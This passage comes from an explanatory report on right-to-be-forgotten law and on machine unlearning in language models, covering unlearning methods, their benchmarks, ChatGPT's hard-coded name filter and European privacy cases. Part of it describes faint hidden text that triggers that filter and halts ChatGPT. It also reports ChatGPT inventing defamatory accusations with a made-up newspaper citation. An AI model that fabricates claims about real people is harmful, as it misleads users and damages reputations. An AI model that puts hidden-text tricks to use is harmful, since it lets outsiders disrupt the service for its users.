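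Some false reports are easy to spot. A reviewer can see at once that a newspaper article or a photograph of a fully dressed politician isn't an intimate image, and a platform that removes it anyway hasn't reviewed it properly. But a reviewer can't tell from an image whether the person in it consented. False reports are therefore most likely to succeed against lawful sexual images, such as an adult performer's videos, an artist's nudes, or pictures that someone posted of themselves and that a hostile ex-partner wants removed. If a performer's videos are down for a week, the performer loses a week's income, and a determined enemy can report the videos again when they return.

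The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative supported criminal penalties but objected to the removal provisions because they lacked safeguards against false reports. Its objection carries some weight because the group has campaigned for years for laws against this kind of abuse, so it is unlikely to be indifferent to victims.

A platform could allow appeals and keep most of the benefit of speed, because an appeal wouldn't delay genuine requests. It could hide the image within 48 hours, tell the person who posted it, and keep it hidden unless they gave their name and a credible account of consent. The notice shouldn't identify who complained, because victims might face retaliation. The platform could also borrow the DSA's rule and suspend people who repeatedly send unfounded requests, which wouldn't delay genuine requests either.

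### What Germany's 24-hour rule did

Germany had earlier set a short deadline for a much wider range of material. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content, such as incitement to hatred or certain insults, within 24 hours. It generally had seven days for less obvious cases, or longer if it referred the decision to a recognised self-regulatory body. Fines for systematic failures could reach €50 million. The DSA replaced most of these rules in 2024.

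*Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Amélie Heldt, 2019) collects figures from the first official reports, which cover the first half of 2018. YouTube removed 27% of about 215,000 reported items, Twitter 11% of about 265,000, and Facebook 21% of only 1,704. These figures didn't match critics' prediction that networks would delete anything doubtful to avoid a fine. If the networks had granted every request, the shares would have been near 100%, as Google's once was for copyright notices.

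However, the low shares aren't conclusive, because they don't show whether the removed items were illegal. The networks also checked reported content against their own rules first, so they may have recorded some removals that the law encouraged as ordinary moderation. Facebook's tiny total reflected users' trouble finding its complaint form, and in 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for counting too few complaints. An evaluation for the German government in 2020 found no clear sign of widespread over-removal.

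The most striking evidence on the other side came in 2024 from the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, its researchers collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, checked later which had disappeared, and had lawyers assess samples of those under national law. The great majority of the deleted comments were legal:

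| Country | Legal share of deleted Facebook comments | Legal share of deleted YouTube comments |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The think tank suggested that NetzDG might explain why Germany had the highest shares of lawful comments among those deleted. Its figures are good evidence that most deleted comments were lawful, but weak evidence about the effect of the law's deadline.

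One problem is that the researchers could see that a comment had been deleted, but not who had deleted it. It might have been the platform, the newspaper or politician running the page, or the person who wrote the comment, and only some of them had reason to worry about a German fine.

Platforms may also remove lawful comments that break their own rules, such as spam. The Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions across the EU in early 2025, when NetzDG was no longer in force, enforced platforms' own terms. One should therefore expect a very high share of deleted comments to be legal in any country, with or without a deadline. Sweden and France, which had no such deadline for hate speech, both came close to that level.

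The remaining gap of about five percentage points between Germany and Sweden could come from over-removal, but the German share would also rise if NetzDG had worked perfectly. If German moderators had removed every illegal comment within an hour and left all the legal ones alone, many illegal comments would have disappeared before the researchers first collected them. Most of the later deletions in the sample would then be legal comments that users or page owners had removed.

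A better test would compare the same kinds of pages before and after January 2018, include a country without the law for comparison, and measure what share of all legal comments the platforms deleted. Only a platform has the deletion records for that. The DSA's database can't replace them because it began in September 2023, when NetzDG was near its end, and it doesn't contain the comments.

NetzDG was also less strict than the Take It Down Act, which probably reduced mistakes. Its 24-hour deadline applied only to obviously illegal content, and networks risked fines for systematically failing to handle complaints, rarely for a single wrong decision. From 2021, networks also had to let users request a review of a decision. The American law applies its deadline to every valid request, penalizes each violation and provides no review, so Germany's experience may understate how many lawful images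 will be removed in the United States.

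## What a developer can do once a request is granted

A search engine or platform that grants a removal request hides a link or deletes a file, which takes seconds. An AI developer has more options, and most of them take more work. It can train a new model without the data, switch off a part of the model that was designed to be switched off for this purpose, adjust the existing model's weights, or leave the weights alone and filter what users see. Retraining comes closest to real removal, and filtering takes by far the least work.

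### Retraining without the data

The developer can delete the material from its training data and retrain the model from scratch. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took 512 high-end chips three days. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or roughly $90,000 if a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent. Leading commercial models cost far more, so no developer will retrain one just to remove Susan's phone number. But a developer can collect requests and leave the data out of the next model, which it was going to train anyway.

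Retraining removes only what the model learned from the deleted examples and from nothing else. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a standard measure of how much a model depends on one example:

memorisation = P(correct answer, trained with the example) − P(correct answer, trained without it)

Suppose a model completes Susan's number correctly 90% of the time if her page was in the training data and almost never if it wasn't. Retraining without her page would then solve her problem. But if ten other pages mention that she is a dentist, the model might get her job right 95% of the time with her page and 93% without it, so retraining would change very little.

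Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of removal "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples not listed in the request. This is much harder, because the developer may be unable to find every example.

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that exact deletion can also endanger the privacy of people who did not request deletion.

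### Models designed for later withdrawal

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining if it plans for removal before training starts. In sharded training, it splits the data into separate parts (shards), trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. If Susan's page is in one of 20 equal shards, the developer retrains only that shard's model, which takes a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. It can save more by storing copies of each small model during training and restarting from the last copy that hadn't been trained on her page.

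The savings shrink quickly as requests arrive. Twenty requests that each affect one random shard would together affect about 13 of the 20 shards on average, and a page with many copies might be in all of them. *Unlearning in LLMs* concludes that sharding is rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage.

A developer could also keep a detailed log of training and replay it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment, and saved copies of the model along the way. To remove an example, the developer returns to a copy saved before the model first saw it, then repeats the rest of the training with a blank in its place. In a test, the replayed model matched one from a separate reference run in all 2,775,208,960 weights. The two runs shared most of their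 code, so the match doesn't rule out a bug that affected both.

The replay took 3,136 seconds to remove a random 5% of the examples, almost as long as the 3,183 seconds of the original training. If m affected examples are in random positions, the developer can expect to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the training, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. Replay is therefore most useful when the unwanted data came late and all at once. The experiments covered only extra training of existing models on a single chip, and the method works only if the training was logged.

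FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), avoids retraining by keeping data collections in separate modules. It is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of several smaller networks called experts and a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data, but Ai2 trained each one on a single collection, such as news, computer code or Reddit posts, alongside a fixed copy of a model trained on public data. Because every expert was trained to work with the same public model, the experts could also work with each other. The operator can withdraw a collection by removing its expert and the matching row of numbers in the router.

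When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about as good at most other tasks. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 points across 24 tasks, below the 51.5 of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data with about twice the computing power. It scored above an ordinary model trained with the same computing power (46.3) and the public model alone (36.9).

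That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a newspaper that wants to license its archive for three years and then withdraw it. The method would not help Susan much, since her number could be in any of the collections and nobody will build a module for each person. Even the newspaper would have to check that the public data didn't also contain copies of its articles.

### Adjusting the weights of an existing model

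Most models have no such log or removable parts, so researchers have concentrated on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model with a short period of extra training. The developer prepares a forget set, such as pages with Susan's number, and a retain set of text that the model should still handle normally. It then trains the model to reduce a combined loss, a number that measures how far the model is from both goals:

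total loss = L_forget + λ × L_retain

The setting λ determines how much the retain set counts. L_retain is usually either the ordinary training loss or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The methods differ mainly in L_forget, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) collects the formulas for it.

**Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. Let p be the probability that the model gives Susan's real number after "Susan's phone number is". Ordinary training on that sentence raises p, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimising

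L_forget = average of log p over the forget set.

Since log p has no lower limit, the loss can keep falling forever.

**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave:

L_forget = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log(p/p₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The setting β controls how quickly the method eases off. For one example with β = 1, the formula simplifies to 2 × log(1 + p/p₀). Suppose the original model gave Susan's number half the time. In the table, "push" means the slope of the loss, or how strongly training still tries to lower log p:

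| Current p | Gradient ascent: loss | Gradient ascent: push | NPO: loss | NPO: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | −5.30 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

By the last row, the phone number is a hundred times less likely than it was. NPO has almost stopped changing the model, but gradient ascent is still changing the weights as strongly as it did at the start, including weights that the model needs for other things. Ren and colleagues also point out that gradient ascent treats every word in the forget set alike. It would make the model less likely to write "phone number is" as well as the digits.

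**Representation misdirection (RMU)** changes what happens inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model to turn forget-set text into a meaningless list while leaving the lists for other text alone:

loss = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

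Here h(x) is the current list for text x, h₀(x) is the original model's list, u is a random direction, c sets how far the target lies along u, and α has the same role as λ.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose Susan's sentence produces (3, 1) and the random target is (6, 8). The squared distance is 3² + 7² = 58. Training moves her sentence to (5, 7), which reduces the distance to 2, but also shifts a plumber's advertisement from (2, 4) to (2, 5). With α = 10, that shift adds 10 to the loss. The total still falls from 58 to 12, so the change counts as an improvement despite some damage to the plumber's page. If the retain set had contained no advertisements, the formula would not have penalized that damage.

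### Filters and other changes to the answer

The remaining options leave the model's weights unchanged. An operator can block finished answers, or it can keep a searchable store of material to be forgotten and check each question against it. If a question matches an entry, the system instructs the model to keep that material confidential. Ren and colleagues suggest running this check while the model prepares its normal answer, so that most users wouldn't have to wait. To handle new requests, the operator only has to add entries to the store.

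A more complicated method changes the scores that a model uses to choose its words. The developer trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracts its scores:

new score = model's score − α × assistant's score

Suppose the main model gives Susan's number a score of 9 and "I don't know" a score of 6, while the assistant gives them 8 and 1. With α = 0.5, the new scores are 5 and 5.5, so "I don't know" ranks higher.

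Subtracting too much would hide things that the model could properly have learned elsewhere. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should answer as it would from the retained data alone. Their method uses one assistant to subtract support that came from the forgotten text and another to restore support from similar retained text. If Susan's job appears on pages that nobody asked to remove, the model should still be able to say that she is a dentist, so training it to refuse every question about her would remove too much.

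### Whether the information is gone

No one has shown that approximate unlearning removes information from a large language model. Ren and colleagues found no theoretical guarantee or direct experimental evidence that gradient ascent and its variants do so. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes models that merely stop giving the information, models in which it is weaker, and models that no longer contain it. The survey puts most gradient-based methods in the first and weakest category and calls true forgetting an open challenge. Knowledge that is only hidden can often be recovered. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods create "an illusion of forgetting".

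It is even harder to tell whether a skill is gone. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that trained a model, without permission, on someone else's worked solutions to maths problems. The model could refuse to answer those problems and still use the methods it learned from them on new ones. To decide whether that skill should disappear, the developer would have to know whether a model trained without the solutions would also have it.

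### Damage to the rest of the model

Removing more from a model doesn't necessarily make the result better. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn facts about 200 invented authors and must then forget some of them. RMU suppressed memorised answers more than SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but it also reduced the model's general usefulness more and ranked lower overall. A version of gradient ascent with a retain set also suppressed the answers well but scored badly on privacy, and it rose in the ranking when the researchers left privacy out of the score.

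A developer can reduce the damage by carefully choosing λ, the weight given to the retain set. In the original NPO experiments, increasing λ improved both forgetting and general performance up to a point, after which it made forgetting worse. The best value probably differs between requests, so a developer can't tune the method once and leave it to run unattended.

### Hundreds of requests in a row

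Most experiments remove everything at once, but real requests arrive over months and years. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested up to 300 successive requests on invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts. They compared each result with a reference model that had never seen the forgotten texts. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the score falls if the model does either better or worse on those texts than the reference. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

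| Method | Forgetting after 60 requests | Forgetting after 300 | Retained knowledge after 300 | School maths after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 50.8% |
| NPO with a retain penalty | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 53.0% |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 57.0% |

Gradient ascent scored zero on forgetting because it had ruined the model, which could no longer solve any maths problems. FIT, the paper's own method, did much better. It skips parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, uses gentler methods on texts that the model depends on more, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most for each request. On a larger model with 14 billion weights, FIT scored 0.89 on forgetting after 300 requests, but maths performance fell from 84.8% to 74.3%, a loss that a company would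 notice in its product.

The team designed both FIT and the main benchmark, so the ranking may favor their method. But other researchers have also found that damage builds up. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that successive removals harm a model more than the same removals made independently, at a similar level of forgetting. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), NPO and training a model to answer "I don't know" both performed moderately well at first and then deteriorated.

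If a hundred people ask a developer to make a model forget sentences of the form "X's phone number is", each removal makes those shared words a little less likely, until the model has trouble using them at all. Later updates can also undo earlier removals. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that the developer has to prevent this without access to the data behind the earlier requests. It proposes limiting each update to changes that should have little effect on earlier removals.

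Developers can also process requests in batches, as *ICCU* (2026) recommends. This reduces the number of updates but makes people wait. Even a test of 300 requests is small, since Google received more than that every day in 2024 under European delisting rules alone. False requests would also do more harm than they do in search. If a developer granted requests automatically, someone who sent thousands of false ones, as the T-shirt sellers did to Google, could damage the model for everyone.

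### What the tests can show

Researchers disagree about how well unlearning works partly because their tests measure different things. Yoon and colleagues examined four well-known benchmarks and asked whether each one compares the result with a model that never saw the forgotten material:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Yes, but several later studies leave it out |
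| MUSE | Books and news | For privacy only |
| RWKU | Facts about real people | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security | No |

Without that comparison, a test typically counts how many words of the correct answer still appear and treats fewer as better, so a model that refuses every question gets an excellent score. But the right count isn't always zero, because a model that had never seen Susan's page might still guess her area code from the town where she works.

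Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that current tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. Some tests teach the model new information, and results vary with the type of task. A model may therefore fail such a test even though it has forgotten the material, or pass while still containing it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that for image classifiers, tests limited to the forgotten category missed traces in similar categories.

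Testing the model isn't enough if the product stores information elsewhere. The survey by Xu and colleagues lists search indexes, caches, an AI agent's long-term memory and messages between agents as places where the information can remain. An assistant might have saved Susan's number in its notes about a customer, and rebuilding an index from an old source could bring the number back months later. So the developer needs to trace these copies and repeat its tests after updates. It should also tell Susan which parts of the product it checked, since "we removed your number" could refer to any of them.

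### Speed, reversal, borders and released copies

The options also differ in how well they fit the rules that the older removal systems developed. The times below are rough estimates and leave out the time needed to decide on the request:

| Option | Time to take effect | Can the developer reverse it? | Can it vary by country? | Effect on weights already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Months, with the next model | Only by retraining or going back to the old model | Only with a separate model for each region | None |
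| Sharding or replay | Hours to nearly a full training run | Yes, if it kept the data or the old weights | Only with separate versions | None |
| Separable module | Minutes, if the module already exists | Yes, by switching it back on | Yes | None |
| Approximate unlearning | Hours or days, plus testing | Only if it kept the old weights | Only with separate versions | None |
| Filter | Minutes to days | Yes | Yes | None |

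Developers need a way to reverse removals because some granted requests turn out to be wrong. Google could restore the links it had delisted over a forged acquittal because each delisting was separate. Unlearning updates are harder to undo individually because each builds on the earlier ones. If a developer had granted 1,000 requests and then learned that request 40 was fraudulent, it would have to go back to the weights from before request 40 and repeat the 960 updates that followed. It could instead put each round of changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be loaded or removed separately, but the original weights would still contain the information. Any quickly reversible option has this drawback, because the information must still be stored somewhere.

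A developer can apply a filter by location, much as Google limits delisting to Europe. But if it changes the weights of its only model, one country's decision applies to users everywhere. Running a second model for Europe would avoid this, but that model would need its own testing and updates, and another country might require yet another version.

After a developer releases an open-weight model, nothing it does to its own copy changes the copies that other people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the old one, which is an ordinary takedown because weights are files. But it can't reach copies on private computers, and other people may have built new models from those copies. A module with an off switch wouldn't help, because whoever has the file controls the switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)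 describes the spread of risks from released weights as irreversible and calls for careful filtering of training data and worst-case testing before release.

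## Requests that chatbots forget a person

In late November 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT would not say the name David Mayer. Typing it anywhere in a conversation brought up the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. Even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had this effect, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Users soon found five more names that ended the chat: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

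The cause was an output filter with the names written into it, as Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) explains. The names caused no errors for software developers who used OpenAI's models directly, so the models could still discuss these people even though ChatGPT could not.

### Why these names

The first such request probably came from Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had blown the whistle on corporate misconduct. ChatGPT was generating false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery, so he threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the statements, but by the middle of that year ChatGPT was failing whenever his name came up.

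Turley, an American law professor, complained publicly in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him. He did not sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza, who sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, wrote online about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name.

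The other cases are harder to explain. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who has lectured on the right to be forgotten, said he had never asked for a block. Nobody seems to know why Faber, a television news anchor, was on the list. Not everyone with a grievance was on it, either. When Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, ChatGPT answered normally.

An OpenAI spokesman told the New York Times that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people "to protect their privacy", but would not discuss individual cases. The company did say that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake, and it lifted that block within days, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a reprint of the Times report.

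It is still unclear which David Mayer, if any, set off the tool. Some people suspected a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. A Chechen militant on a terrorist watch list had once used the historian's name as an alias, so the historian spent his last years dealing with frozen payments and disrupted travel. OpenAI would not say whether there was a connection.

### What a blocked name takes away

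A filter that looks for a name can't distinguish one David Mayer from another. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that ChatGPT refused to respond to a user who had changed their name in it to David Mayer. Otherwise the harm to namesakes was mostly hypothetical, as in Ars Technica's example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list and has a pupil called David Mayer.

The block also gave strangers a way to stop ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, put the name in very faint letters on a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it reached the name, and someone who hadn't noticed the letters would not have known why. A website owner could keep ChatGPT from reading a page by hiding a blocked name in it.

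A European delisting removes only particular links, but OpenAI's filter removed everything about a person. In Hood's case, it hid both the false claim that he had gone to prison and the true story that he had exposed wrongdoing. There was also no decision letter to appeal. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) asks whether people need a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten.

However, blocking the whole name reliably stopped the false stories. A filter aimed only at the prison claim would have to recognise it in every wording and language, and would miss some versions. A company worried about a lawsuit is likely to choose the cruder option, at least while only a few people have complained.

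### What developers ask for and promise

OpenAI opened a removal form in spring 2023. The form asked people for their name, email address and country, and whether they were a public figure. It also asked for the prompts that had made the model mention them, with screenshots of the answers. They had to swear that the details were correct, and OpenAI said it might not grant every request.

Later that year, Meta opened a form for requests about personal information from other sources that it used to train its AI. When several artists asked Meta to delete their data, it replied that it could not process the requests until they sent evidence that its AI's answers contained their personal information. Under this requirement, people may know that a company trained on their website, but they can't get anything deleted until they find a prompt that makes the AI reveal their information.

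Google has let people use its help pages to object to the use of their data in its Gemini chatbot or to ask for a correction. In its 2025 privacy policy, Anthropic promised "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal information in answers from its chatbot Claude, but warned that the complexity of its models might make this impossible. OpenAI gave a similar warning in its policy and offered to remove the information from ChatGPT's output instead, so people who want a fact about them corrected may only be able to have it removed.

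Developers have some reason to ask for a prompt and a screenshot, because they can't act on a complaint they don't understand. But a prompt is much weaker evidence than the web address in a delisting request. A Google reviewer can open the address and see the page in question, while a developer who repeats the prompt may get a different answer because chatbot output is partly random.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers to a certain question contain a false story about Susan. A reviewer who asks the question ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing the story (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer would have to ask about 149 times. The same calculation applies after a fix, so ten answers without the story are weak evidence that the fix worked. A chatbot with many millions of users could still repeat the story often.

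None of the four companies appears to publish how many of these requests it receives, grants and refuses, although Google publishes those figures for delisting. Outsiders therefore can't check, for example, whether people with lawyers get better results than everyone else.

### An invented story has no page to delist

When a Google search turns up a page that says something false about Susan, she can ask Google to delist the page or ask the publisher to correct it. Turley could do neither, because there was no page behind what ChatGPT wrote about him. It wrote that someone had accused him of sexual harassment on a 2018 trip to Alaska with law students, while he was teaching at Georgetown. Turley had never taught there, neither the trip nor the accusation had happened, and the *Washington Post* article that ChatGPT cited did not exist.

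A language model can produce such a story because it writes words that are likely to come next. Another law professor had asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment at American law schools, with quotations from newspapers. Many real news stories contain a professor, a university, an accusation and a quotation, so an answer with the same elements is likely even when it is false. Turley's name, Georgetown and the *Washington Post* all appear in real articles, and ChatGPT could have combined them without any article having accused him.

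This leaves the developer with nothing obvious to delete. It could remove every page that mentions Turley, but those pages are mostly accurate, and removing them might lead the model to make up more about him. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models may make up details when they have little information to tell one person from another.

True articles may have contributed to the false answer about Hood. Reports about the misconduct mentioned him because he had exposed it, and the model apparently got his role wrong. If OpenAI had retrained the model without those reports, it would have removed the evidence that he was the whistleblower.

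Developers may do better to give the chatbot accurate information to look up, or to train it to admit that it doesn't know. They can also suppress the false story itself. They could reasonably ask for less proof than Google does when someone claims a page is false, because a story the model made up, unlike a web page, has no publisher who vouches for it and may be right. Removing the story also doesn't limit anyone's freedom of expression.

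A corrupt official could describe a true report as an AI invention. Developers could deal with most of these cases by searching for a source before deciding. If a newspaper did report the claim, they should weigh privacy against the public interest, as Google does. If they find no source, they should suppress the claim without asking the person to prove it false.

### Two complaints and a fine that led to Ireland

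noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, has brought two complaints about false answers from ChatGPT. In the first, ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birth date for a public figure. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. noyb wanted the Austrian data protection authority to investigate how OpenAI ensures accuracy, to make the company reveal what data it held about the person, and to fine it.

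noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending in late 2025, 19 months after the group filed it on 29 April 2024. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May 2024. In June OpenAI answered the request for data, though noyb thought the answer was still incomplete. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone, and in January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit.

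The second complaint concerns a man in Norway. ChatGPT generated a claim that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to stop it from producing inaccurate results. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer produced the claim. The Irish authority had taken the lead by the end of June 2025, and the case was still pending in early 2026.

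noyb's first demand in the Norwegian case shows how hard it is to apply the old remedy. OpenAI could delete a saved conversation that contains the accusation, but this would not affect the next answer, which the model writes from scratch. The demand for fine-tuning at least addresses the cause. It is also more than any developer can guarantee, since no one knows how to make a language model always accurate about everyone.

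Both complaints went to Ireland because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cases that affect people across the EU. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised it in February 2024.

The same rule undid the best-known penalty against a chatbot. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante accused the company of five things:

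1. It had not reported a data breach in March 2023.
2. It had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data.
3. Its privacy policy was inadequate.
4. It did not check users' ages.
5. It had not carried out an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

OpenAI gave ten grounds for overturning the decision. On 18 March 2026 the judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026) accepted the first, that the Garante was not the competent authority, and did not need to consider the others. The judge agreed that the Garante was entitled to open its case in January 2024, when OpenAI had no recognised European office, but held that it should have sent the file to Ireland in February because it had not yet made a final decision.

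The Garante argued that the rule covers only continuing violations, and that those it punished had ended before February 2024. The Tribunale di Roma found no legal basis for this distinction. European guidelines from 2019 say that such questions "mainly" concern continuing violations, which does not exclude others. The court added that if the type of violation determined who could decide a case, a court would have to examine the substance of the case to find out who that was. Other countries' authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

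So the court did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. That question matters for forget requests because Article 17 makes unlawful use of someone's data a ground for erasure. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. The judge's full reasons became available only on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

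The Italian fine had been the only final decision by a European privacy authority about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Shortly after the fine, an official from another country said that country's decision was ready for publication, but sixteen months later it had not appeared.

Regulators got more from OpenAI by acting quickly. In March 2023 Italy's Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from handling Italians' data, and within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, added a way to opt out of training and introduced age checks. The Irish authority later persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. These changes helped people who wanted to keep their data out of future models, but they did not establish what a company must do for someone whose data is already in a model.

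### Whether the weights contain personal data

Article 17 gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, so whether it applies to a model itself depends on whether the model's weights contain any. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, and the Danish authority took a similar view. According to Staufer's summary, they thought that a language model learns statistical relationships between tokens and does not store personal data. On this view, Susan has rights over the training files and over what the chatbot says about her, but not over the model itself. A filter on the chatbot's answers might be all the law requires.

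The EDPB disagreed with this as a general rule. In December 2024, after the Irish authority asked for guidance on AI models, the EDPB said in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". A developer that calls its model anonymous has to assess whether anyone could get personal data out of it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of this happening, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions, has to be insignificant.

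The EDPB's position fits the evidence better. A compressed file contains a sentence if a program can recover it, even though nobody can read the sentence in the file directly. The same reasoning applies to a model's weights, although Hamburg is right that nobody can open them and read a sentence about Susan. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel, so it would be odd to say that a model can never contain a phone number. Hamburg's view is more convincing for facts that a model only guesses, for example when it infers from an Italian name that someone speaks Italian.

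The disadvantage of the EDPB's approach is that it gives no general answer. Each developer has to test its own models, and the result may change when someone invents a better way to extract data.

The French authority, the CNIL, says that when a model does contain personal data, people can exercise their rights over the model itself. It says the developer should retrain the model if this isn't disproportionate, and otherwise use other measures, such as robust filters. Retraining a large model for one person would nearly always be disproportionate, so Susan would probably get a filter under either view.

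The dispute matters more for weights that anyone can download, because their developer can't rely on a filter to withhold personal data. If the weights contain personal data, everyone who runs a copy may have legal duties to the people the data describes. And if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator could have a reason to restrict the model itself as well as the product built on it.

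In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Information would not be personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely way of identifying the person it is about. This could help a company that runs someone else's model, but it would hardly help if the model gives out people's names and addresses.

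Another part of the proposal dealt with sensitive data, such as health information. A company that found such data in a model would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's output. Accepting suppression in place of removal seems realistic, given how badly unlearning works, but companies should also have to test the suppression against rephrased questions.

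### Finding out what a model connects with a name

Someone who wants a model to forget them usually can't list what it should forget, because they don't know what it has learned about them. Most privacy tests of language models measure how much a model leaks overall, such as how many email addresses it reveals. Staufer instead tried to measure which facts a model connects with a particular person.

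The test, called WikiMem, uses 243 kinds of facts from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. Each kind of fact has several sentence templates, such as "[name]'s occupation is [value]". The test fills in the true value and 100 false ones taken from other people, then compares the probability the model assigns to each sentence.

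It can't simply pick the likeliest sentence, because models expect some answers for almost anybody. Teachers are more common than dentists, for example. So the test uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher when a sentence is more surprising to the model, and corrects it in two ways:

score = [NLL("This person", value) − NLL(name, value)] − average of [NLL("This person", value) − NLL(similar name, value)]

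The first bracket shows how much less surprising the value becomes when the sentence names the person. The second subtracts the effect of names that merely look similar, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Here is how this might work for Susan the dentist, with invented numbers:

| Subject of the sentence | NLL for "dentist" | NLL for "teacher" |
|---|---|---|
| Susan | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| "This person" | 12.0 | 9.0 |
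| Similar names, on average | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| **Score for Susan** | (12 − 8) − (12 − 11) = **3.0** | (9 − 7.5) − (9 − 8) = **0.5** |

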